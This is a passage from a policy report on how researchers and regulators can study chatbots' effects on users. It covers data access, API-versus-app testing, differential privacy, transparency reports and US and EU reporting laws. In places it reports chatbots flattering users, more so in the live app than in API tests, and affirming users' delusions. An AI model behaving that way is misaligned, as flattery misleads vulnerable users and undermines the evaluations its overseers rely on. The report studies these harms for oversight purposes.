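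Simulated users are best for situations too dangerous to try on real people. A researcher can have a model play a suicidal teenager a thousand times, changing one detail at a time. De Freitas and colleagues used simulated users to test farewells on companion apps. The results depend on how well the model imitates a person, and a simulated teenager may write more clearly and give up less easily than a real teenager.

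A company can summarise real conversations without letting anyone read them. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, then groups similar summaries and drops groups with too few users. The dropped groups may include the rare harms that matter most. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 10 in a sample of 100,000. If the smallest group allowed were 50 messages, all 10 would be dropped. The company also chooses which questions to study, although it could run analyses written by outsiders.

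### Developer access and the live chatbot

Researchers usually run automated tests through an API, an interface that lets developers send prompts to a model from their own software. This is faster than typing into the chatbot, and companies permit it. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results also hold for the chatbots the public uses. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. They turned memory off, started a new chat for every prompt and repeated each test five times.

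Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chatbots. Repeated answers to the same question agreed in 96.9 percent of cases through the API and 94.8 percent in the chatbots. The rankings also differed. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse in ChatGPT.

The largest gap between API and chatbot results was in sycophancy. The researchers took posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute, and wrote a second version of each with the moral roles reversed. A model that took the writer's side both times counted as sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this 28.4 percentage points more often through the API than in the chatbot, and one version of Gemini 19 points more often. A regulator who relied on API tests could therefore approve a model that flatters people much more in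 the app than it did in testing.

The cause is unknown. Chatbots add hidden instructions to each prompt, but when the researchers added approximate copies of these to the API prompts, the average gap in accuracy barely changed. Companies do not disclose exactly which model answers in the app, so the app and the API may have used slightly different models. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and their gaps may be larger or smaller. API tests remain useful for comparing models under controlled conditions, but researchers need to test ChatGPT itself to establish what it tells its users.

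Such tests are slow and may break a company's rules. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours to avoid burdening the services. At that pace, sending the roughly 7,300 prompts for one chatbot through a single account would take six days. Wang and colleagues also warn that a chatbot's terms of service may forbid automated use of its website, even for research.

### A workable scheme

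A good scheme would protect data according to its sensitivity, because most questions about a chatbot do not require reading private conversations.

Records of model versions and tests reveal the least about users' private lives. For every conversation in a study, researchers need to know which model answered, what instructions it had, and which A/B test, if any, the conversation was part of. Zhang and colleagues had no such records for Character.AI. Companies should also keep retired models available for research, because otherwise nobody can repeat a test of a retired model such as GPT-4o. This seems feasible, since Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the models it has released publicly.

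Researchers could compute statistics on conversations in a secure room, either a physical room or a closed computer system, and take out only results that have been checked. The EU's rules already require individual logins, records of who opened what, and enough computing power for the research. Burnat and Davidson propose combining such rooms with differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to make it hard to tell whether a particular person is in the data. Including or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy.

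With ε = 0.1, including one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, and the noise added to a count of people is typically about 14. This makes no practical difference to a count of 840,000 but could make a count of 20 useless. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about large groups. To study a few people who came to serious harm, researchers would need consent and the actual text.

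Users could consent through a button in the chatbot, as Nicholas suggests. The company could show the invitation to a random sample of users, and a university could then explain the study and collect consent. Some people would still refuse, but researchers could check whether they differed from those who accepted in basic ways, such as age group and amount of use. Researchers cannot make this comparison in current donation studies because they do not know who never saw the invitation.

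Removing names is not enough when there is no consent. In 2006 AOL released some 20 million searches by about 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified a 62-year-old woman in Georgia from what she had typed. Chats contain far more detail than searches. One safeguard is to release only text that many people have entered, but this would remove nearly every long conversation.

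The EU faced a similar problem in July 2026, when it decided how Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including some chatbots (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches*, a critique of the draft measures, welcomed the move from simple frequency limits to rules based on a query's length and the names in it, but found remaining weaknesses. De-identified chats should stay in the secure room if even short searches are this hard to anonymise.

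The scheme also needs someone to check the data the company provides. Facebook added noise to the Social Science One data to protect privacy, but its serious error was leaving out users. An auditor could have found the omission before anyone published research based on the data by comparing the number of users in the dataset with Facebook's own totals.

### Protection for outside testers

Researchers who test the live product need protection from account bans and lawsuits. OpenAI's terms forbid people to extract ChatGPT's output automatically. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and a judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. A small research group might not be able to afford to defend itself against such a lawsuit, even if it wins.

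Since 2022, American prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and a study of whether chatbots flatter users or give bad advice may not count as security research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A law would be safer, because a company can withdraw its promise. Nicholas also wants legislators to protect tools that let users donate their chats to researchers without the company's permission, as Ad Observatory volunteers did with the ads they saw.

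The protection should cover only testers who use their own accounts or those of people who have agreed, keep to a reasonable number of prompts, and tell the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. The limits that Wang and colleagues set for themselves are a sensible model. A competitor that copied answers to train its own chatbot would not qualify.

### The objections on privacy and cost

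The Cambridge Analytica scandal is the strongest warning against giving researchers broad access to data, because the data came from an academic. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered a personality quiz that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect information about their friends, so Kogan obtained data on as many as 87 million people. He passed much of it to the consultancy. Facebook could not recall the copies and had no reliable way to check whether anyone had deleted them.

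A secure room would have prevented most of this, because Kogan could not have taken the data away. Vetting might have uncovered his commercial partner. Even with both safeguards, chatbot data would carry some risk, because people write to chatbots about their husbands, patients and friends, who have not consented. A researcher might recognise a neighbour, and a collection of intimate chats would attract hackers and, in some countries, the police. These are good reasons to keep samples small, delete them on a fixed date and exclude text when statistics are enough.

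Refusing researchers all access on privacy grounds is harder to justify because the company already holds the same conversations and courts can order their release. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations despite its privacy objections. The users had no say in this, and a research scheme that required their consent and kept the data in a secure room would respect them more.

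Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for OpenAI. If a secure room and its staff cost $10 million a year, that would be 1 percent of OpenAI's annualized ad revenue as of August 2026. A start-up could not afford its own room but might share one run by a university or a statistics office. The DSA's size threshold exempts start-ups from the expense.

Handling data access requests also takes regulators' staff time. In autumn 2025 Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 companies with designated services. If each of the 602 planned requests took an official ten working days, the work would occupy about 27 people for a year. Regulators could reduce it by approving a university's security arrangements once instead of for every project. They could also have companies release standard tables of A/B test results, which contain no conversations and could be used by many teams.

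## Transparency reports

A transparency report is a regular public report in which a company gives figures on harms, rules and enforcement on its service. Anyone can read one, while few people will apply for a company's data. Google started the practice in 2010 with counts of government requests. In 2018 YouTube and Facebook began reporting how much content they removed for breaking their own rules.

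### Removals and exposure

A count of removed posts measures a company's activity. It rises when moderators find a larger share of harmful posts, but also when users publish more of them, and it doesn't show how many people saw a post before it was removed. Prevalence measures exposure, as the share of all views that show a particular kind of harmful content. A company can estimate it by having reviewers check the content shown in a random sample of views.

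In the example below, a harmful post gets an average of 2 views if the company removes it and 8 if it does not.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 2 million | 5 million |
| Removals | 1 million | 2 million |
| Harmful posts left online | 1 million | 3 million |
| Views of harmful posts | 10 million | 28 million |
| All views | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Prevalence | 0.10% | 0.28% |

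The company could truthfully announce that it had doubled its removals, although its users saw nearly three times as much harmful material.

Facebook first published the prevalence of hate speech in November 2020, when it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views contained some. For years it had publicised a more flattering figure, the share of removed posts that its software found before any user reported them. For hate speech this was about 95 percent. The calculation left out posts that Facebook never removed, so missing more of them would not lower the figure. In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported an internal estimate that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3 to 5 percent of hate speech views. Facebook replied, correctly, that prevalence was the better measure, and said it had fallen by almost half in three quarters.

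Prevalence has weaknesses too. A rate of 5 views in 10,000 can mean that everybody occasionally sees a hateful post or that a few people see hateful posts all day. Prevalence also covers only what the company's rules forbid, which helps explain why Béjar thought Meta's reports could greatly understate users' bad experiences.

### The report that Facebook held back

In 2021 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, was tracking which Facebook posts drew the most engagement, and right-wing commentators often led his lists. Facebook objected that engagement was a poor measure of what most people saw. On August 18 it published its first report on the most widely viewed content in American users' feeds, covering April to June. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook “transparency report” turns out to be anything but* (2021) called the report an apparent response to Roose's coverage.

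Two days later the New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared a similar report covering January to March and shelved it because executives feared it would make the company look bad. The most viewed link in that report was a news story about a Florida doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nearly 54 million American users had seen it, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021). Facebook then released the report. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company had wanted to make "key fixes to the system" first, and admitted that it was "guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company". Stone's link to the report later expired, but Hendrix (2021) republished the file in *Document*.

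The shelved report showed that the vaccine story, which anti-vaccine accounts liked to share, had reached a huge audience during the vaccination campaign. This was not evidence that Facebook had failed to enforce its rules, because the story was accurate and noted that nobody had found a link between the vaccine and the death. If a company can withhold the report for a bad quarter, the reports it does publish can all be accurate and still give a false picture of the year. Fixing publication dates in advance makes this harder, because readers will notice a missing report.

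Facebook's choice of measure also mattered. It ranked content by reach, the number of people who saw an item at least once. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook’s Most Popular Content* (2021) instead counted how many times each item appeared (its impressions) in the feeds of 1,315 volunteers between July and September. Many sensationalist news and opinion sites appeared more often than mainstream news. A site that 1,000 people see once has ten times the reach of a site that 100 people see 20 times each, but only half the impressions. The volunteers were a tiny sample, but Facebook could have published both rankings for all its users.

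### Reports and ad repositories under the Digital Services Act

The DSA takes some of these choices away from companies. All but the smallest online services must report on their content moderation at least once a year, and very large ones every six months. They must give figures for government orders, notices about illegal content, moderation on their own initiative and users' complaints. They must also describe their automated tools and indicate how often these make mistakes. The European Commission has prescribed standard templates, so a company can no longer pick its own categories each year.

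The DSA requires very large platforms to break down the accuracy of their automated moderation by language, but this requirement doesn't cover ChatGPT because it is designated as a search engine. Researchers have already found major inconsistencies between languages in how chatbots handle questions about elections.

From January 2027 OpenAI must also keep a public, searchable repository of the ads it shows in the EU. Each entry must show the ad's content, who the advertiser was, who paid for the ad, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached in each country. The entry must stay up for a year after the ad last ran. Amazon argued in court that such a repository would expose confidential business information, but the EU's General Court dismissed its case in November 2025.

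A journalist could use OpenAI's repository to check whether a diet company aimed its ads at young women. But an ad's entry would not show what users had been discussing when the ad appeared, so the journalist could not tell whether people saw it after describing an eating disorder. OpenAI could provide much of this missing information without exposing any chats by listing the broad topics of the conversations in which each ad ran.

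### What OpenAI already reports

OpenAI published DSA reports for 2024 and 2025, before the designation. In both years, it received no orders from EU governments to remove illegal content. The 2024 report describes how the company closes accounts, disables links to shared conversations and removes customised versions of ChatGPT from its store.

Some of the figures need careful reading. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings to users under suspensions and counts several actions against one piece of content separately. OpenAI also calculates the median response time for a category from the medians of its subcategories, regardless of how many reports each received. Suppose one subcategory has 9,900 reports and a median of one hour, and two others have 50 reports each and medians of 40 and 60 hours. OpenAI's method gives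 40 hours for the category, although the true median is about one hour.

The 2024 report includes little about accuracy beyond a 42 percent improvement in the company's moderation software on an internal test. It doesn't give the starting score, so readers can't tell how many harmful messages the software misses or how many harmless ones it flags.

The largest omission is harm caused by the chatbot itself, a gap that comes from the law's origin in social media. The reports cover how a company enforces its rules against users who might break them. When ChatGPT encourages someone's delusion, the user has broken no rule and there may be nothing to remove. The sycophantic GPT-4o update fell within the period of the 2025 report but doesn't clearly fit any of its categories.

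Users can report harmful answers, and these reports could be useful data. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a small test from September 2025. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old in Ireland submitted 20 reports about ChatGPT's answers and got one reply within two weeks, which did not identify the report it was about. OpenAI may have acted on some of the other reports without replying.

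OpenAI also publishes counts that no EU law requires. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, it sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearinghouse for such reports in the first half of 2026. It sent about 75,000 in the first half of 2025 and 947 in the first half of 2024. More users, more uploaded images, better detection and more abuse could each have contributed to the increase. The reports help police, but readers cannot tell from the totals whether children are safer.

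### California's crisis referral count

From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies that offer companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They must give the number of times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing harmful answers. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) states that the report "shall include only the information listed", so it cannot include the number of users or conversations, which would put the referral count in context.

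A count of crisis referrals alone could mislead readers about which chatbot is safer. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts in 10,000 conversations with chatbot A and 40,000 with chatbot B. A refers users to a crisis service in 9,000 of these conversations and B does so in 20,000. B would report more than twice as many referrals, even though it failed to make one in half of these conversations, compared with a tenth for A.

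An earlier draft of the law would have produced more informative reports. The version of July 3, 2025, summarised in California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second figure would have measured the chatbot's own conduct. The trade group TechNet objected that the reporting and audit requirements would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. The final law still requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods", but does not require them to report the results.

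Oregon and Washington have since passed laws imposing similar duties, which take effect in January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out how they differ. Oregon requires a public report by December 31 each year on referrals in the previous calendar year, so a referral made in January 2027 might not appear in the published figures until December 2028. Washington requires companies to disclose the number of referrals on their websites and in their apps. Washington's law also covers signs of eating disorders, and Oregon's defines companion chatbots more narrowly. A company could therefore report different referral rates in the two states for a product that behaves identically in both.

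California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. The law replaces SB 243's protections for minors with a longer list. From July 2027, companies that admit minors must publish a child safety policy and assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The public policy needs only a "high-level description" and need not include any rates of harm, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). Outside audits begin by 2029, but any audit report the state's attorney general obtains is confidential.

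Legislators removed some of the bill's transparency measures over the summer. The June version, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would have had the attorney general publish a yearly report on the audits and give researchers anonymised audit data. It would also have let people who reported an incident to a company read other people's reports. The final law still requires a way to report incidents, but only to the company.

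Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) has proposed a better model for the state. Companies would report chatbots' inappropriate answers to users in crisis as well as referrals to crisis services, and would send the state an annual report on users' complaints. After a year, the commission would check whether the data was useful, so that legislators could change a badly chosen measure.

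### Voluntary reports, system cards and the transparency index

When AI companies release a model, they often publish a system card that describes its abilities, risks and test results. System cards mostly contain tests from before the release, so they can show how a model answered difficult prompts but not what happened to its users. There are exceptions. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI reported that, in a random sample of real answers to free users, sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o. It didn't give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 10 percent of answers to 3.1, or from 1 percent to 0.31. OpenAI's 2025 estimates of distress among its users gave more information about what happens after release than any system card.

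The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Companies disclosed especially little about how people used their main models after release and what effect this had. The fall partly reflects changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. Without those two, the average would still have been only about 45.

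The index measures disclosure, so a company could gain points by publishing alarming figures about its users. This is a sensible way to reward openness, but buyers should not read the score as a safety rating. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed how 13 organisations document the effects of their models and found uneven progress. It also warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure, as with California's confidential audit reports.

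### What a useful chatbot report would contain

A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so the nearest equivalent of prevalence is the share of conversations that contain a harmful response. A regulator could require figures for a short list of harms, such as encouraging self-harm, affirming a delusion or pressing a user not to leave.

| Subject | What the company would publish |
|---|---|
| Harmful responses | Share of conversations, share of users, and number of users affected repeatedly |
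| Long conversations | The same rates for each range of conversation length |
| Minors | The same rates for ages 13–15 and 16–17, with the error rate of the age checks |
| Missed cases | An estimate from a random sample, with its margin of error |
| Launch decisions | The measures that decided each major update, and any that got worse |
| Changes of method | Results from the old and new methods for the same period |

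The rate per conversation measures how often harmful responses occur, and the rate per user measures what share of people receive them. Suppose two chatbots each have 100,000 users and a million conversations, 1,000 of which contain one harmful response. In one, the harmful responses go to 1,000 different people, or 1 percent of users. In the other, 50 people, or 0.05 percent of users, receive 20 each. The rate per conversation is 0.1 percent for both, but the second chatbot's company should find out what is happening to those 50 people.

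Long conversations need their own figures because combining them with short ones can hide how often they go wrong. If 5 percent of conversations are long and 2 percent of those go wrong, while only 0.02 percent of short ones do, the overall rate is about 0.12 percent. If the company then attracts many people with quick questions and the long share drops to 2 percent, the overall rate halves to about 0.06 percent, even though the chatbot has not improved. Length should include earlier sessions that the chatbot remembers, because a user can start a new chat every morning and continue the same story.

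To estimate missed cases, reviewers must check conversations that the software did not flag. Suppose software flags 10,000 of 10 million conversations and reviewers confirm that 7,000 are harmful. They then check a random 20,000 of the remaining 9.99 million and find 4 harmful ones. That suggests about 2,000 missed cases, so the software found roughly 78 percent of the total. With only 4 cases, the plausible number missed ranges from about 500 to 5,100. The company should publish that range and could narrow it by sampling more heavily from conversations that the software almost flagged.

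The figures on launch decisions would show whether a company still lets user approval or return visits outweigh other evidence. The company could report that a new version raised daily use and scored worse on a sycophancy test without revealing its training methods.

Comparing different companies' reports is harder than comparing one company's reports over time. A companion app may attract lonelier users than a homework assistant, and would then have more distressed users however well it responded to them. Regulators should therefore use common definitions to compare how often each chatbot responds badly once a user shows distress. The DSA's templates suggest that regulators can impose a common format, though it will take longer to agree on what counts as affirming a delusion than on what counts as a government order.

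### Definitions, detectors and figures nobody can check

Companies that write their own definitions can improve their reported results without changing the product. In January 2025 Meta narrowed its rules on hateful content, so some posts that used to count towards prevalence no longer did. A chatbot company could likewise decide that praise for a reckless plan is harmful only if the user mentions a mental illness. Publishing the definitions with examples of borderline cases would at least let readers notice such changes.

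Publishing a figure can also distort the product. If newspapers rank chatbots by crisis referrals, a company may raise its count by showing a helpline number whenever someone mentions a bad day. People who need the helpline may then learn to ignore it. Reporting unnecessary referrals alongside missed ones would reduce this incentive.

Detection software misses some cases and flags others wrongly, and a new version can change the results as much as a change in users' behaviour. The company could run the old and new software on the same conversations for one quarter and publish both results, as statistical offices do when they change how they measure unemployment. Scanning conversations for signs of illness also affects privacy, even if no person reads most of them. Small companies would need lighter reporting requirements, because a firm with few users would have too few cases for a meaningful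 rate and might identify someone by publishing the count.

Figures that nobody outside a company can check are little better than the company's word. In 2022 EY confirmed that Facebook had calculated its enforcement figures using its stated methods, but this kind of audit does not show that those methods measure what harms users.

### Free-speech challenges

In the United States, a company can challenge a reporting law as compelled speech, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and to give figures on their enforcement against each.

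X sued to block California's law in September 2023. A district judge refused to block it, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that X would probably win its challenge to the reporting requirements. The court reasoned that a company that has to explain how it defines hate speech or disinformation is taking a position on a political controversy, so the reports were more than factual statements about a product. In February 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce those requirements. X sued over a similar New York law in June 2025.

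SB 243's referral count is easier to defend because counting referrals involves no political judgement. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising, although courts disagree about how far that principle extends beyond advertisements. The more useful report proposed here would carry more legal risk, particularly if a state asked companies to define excessive flattery or misinformation for themselves. The state could reduce that risk by asking for scores on a named test or counts under a published clinical definition.

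Adam's Law may face a stronger challenge over its risk assessments. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material. A court could rule differently on chatbots, because a chatbot company assesses its own product's answers rather than other people's posts. JCOTS notes an unresolved debate over whether chatbots' answers are protected speech and whether users have a right to receive them. A company's mandatory report about those answers could be protected even if the answers are not.

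A state can avoid part of this problem by settling, because the company agrees to the terms. Those terms could include public reporting, although the states' settlement with Meta apparently keeps the audit reports confidential. Americans will also be able to read the reports that OpenAI publishes under the DSA, but the figures on moderation and ads will cover only users in the EU.
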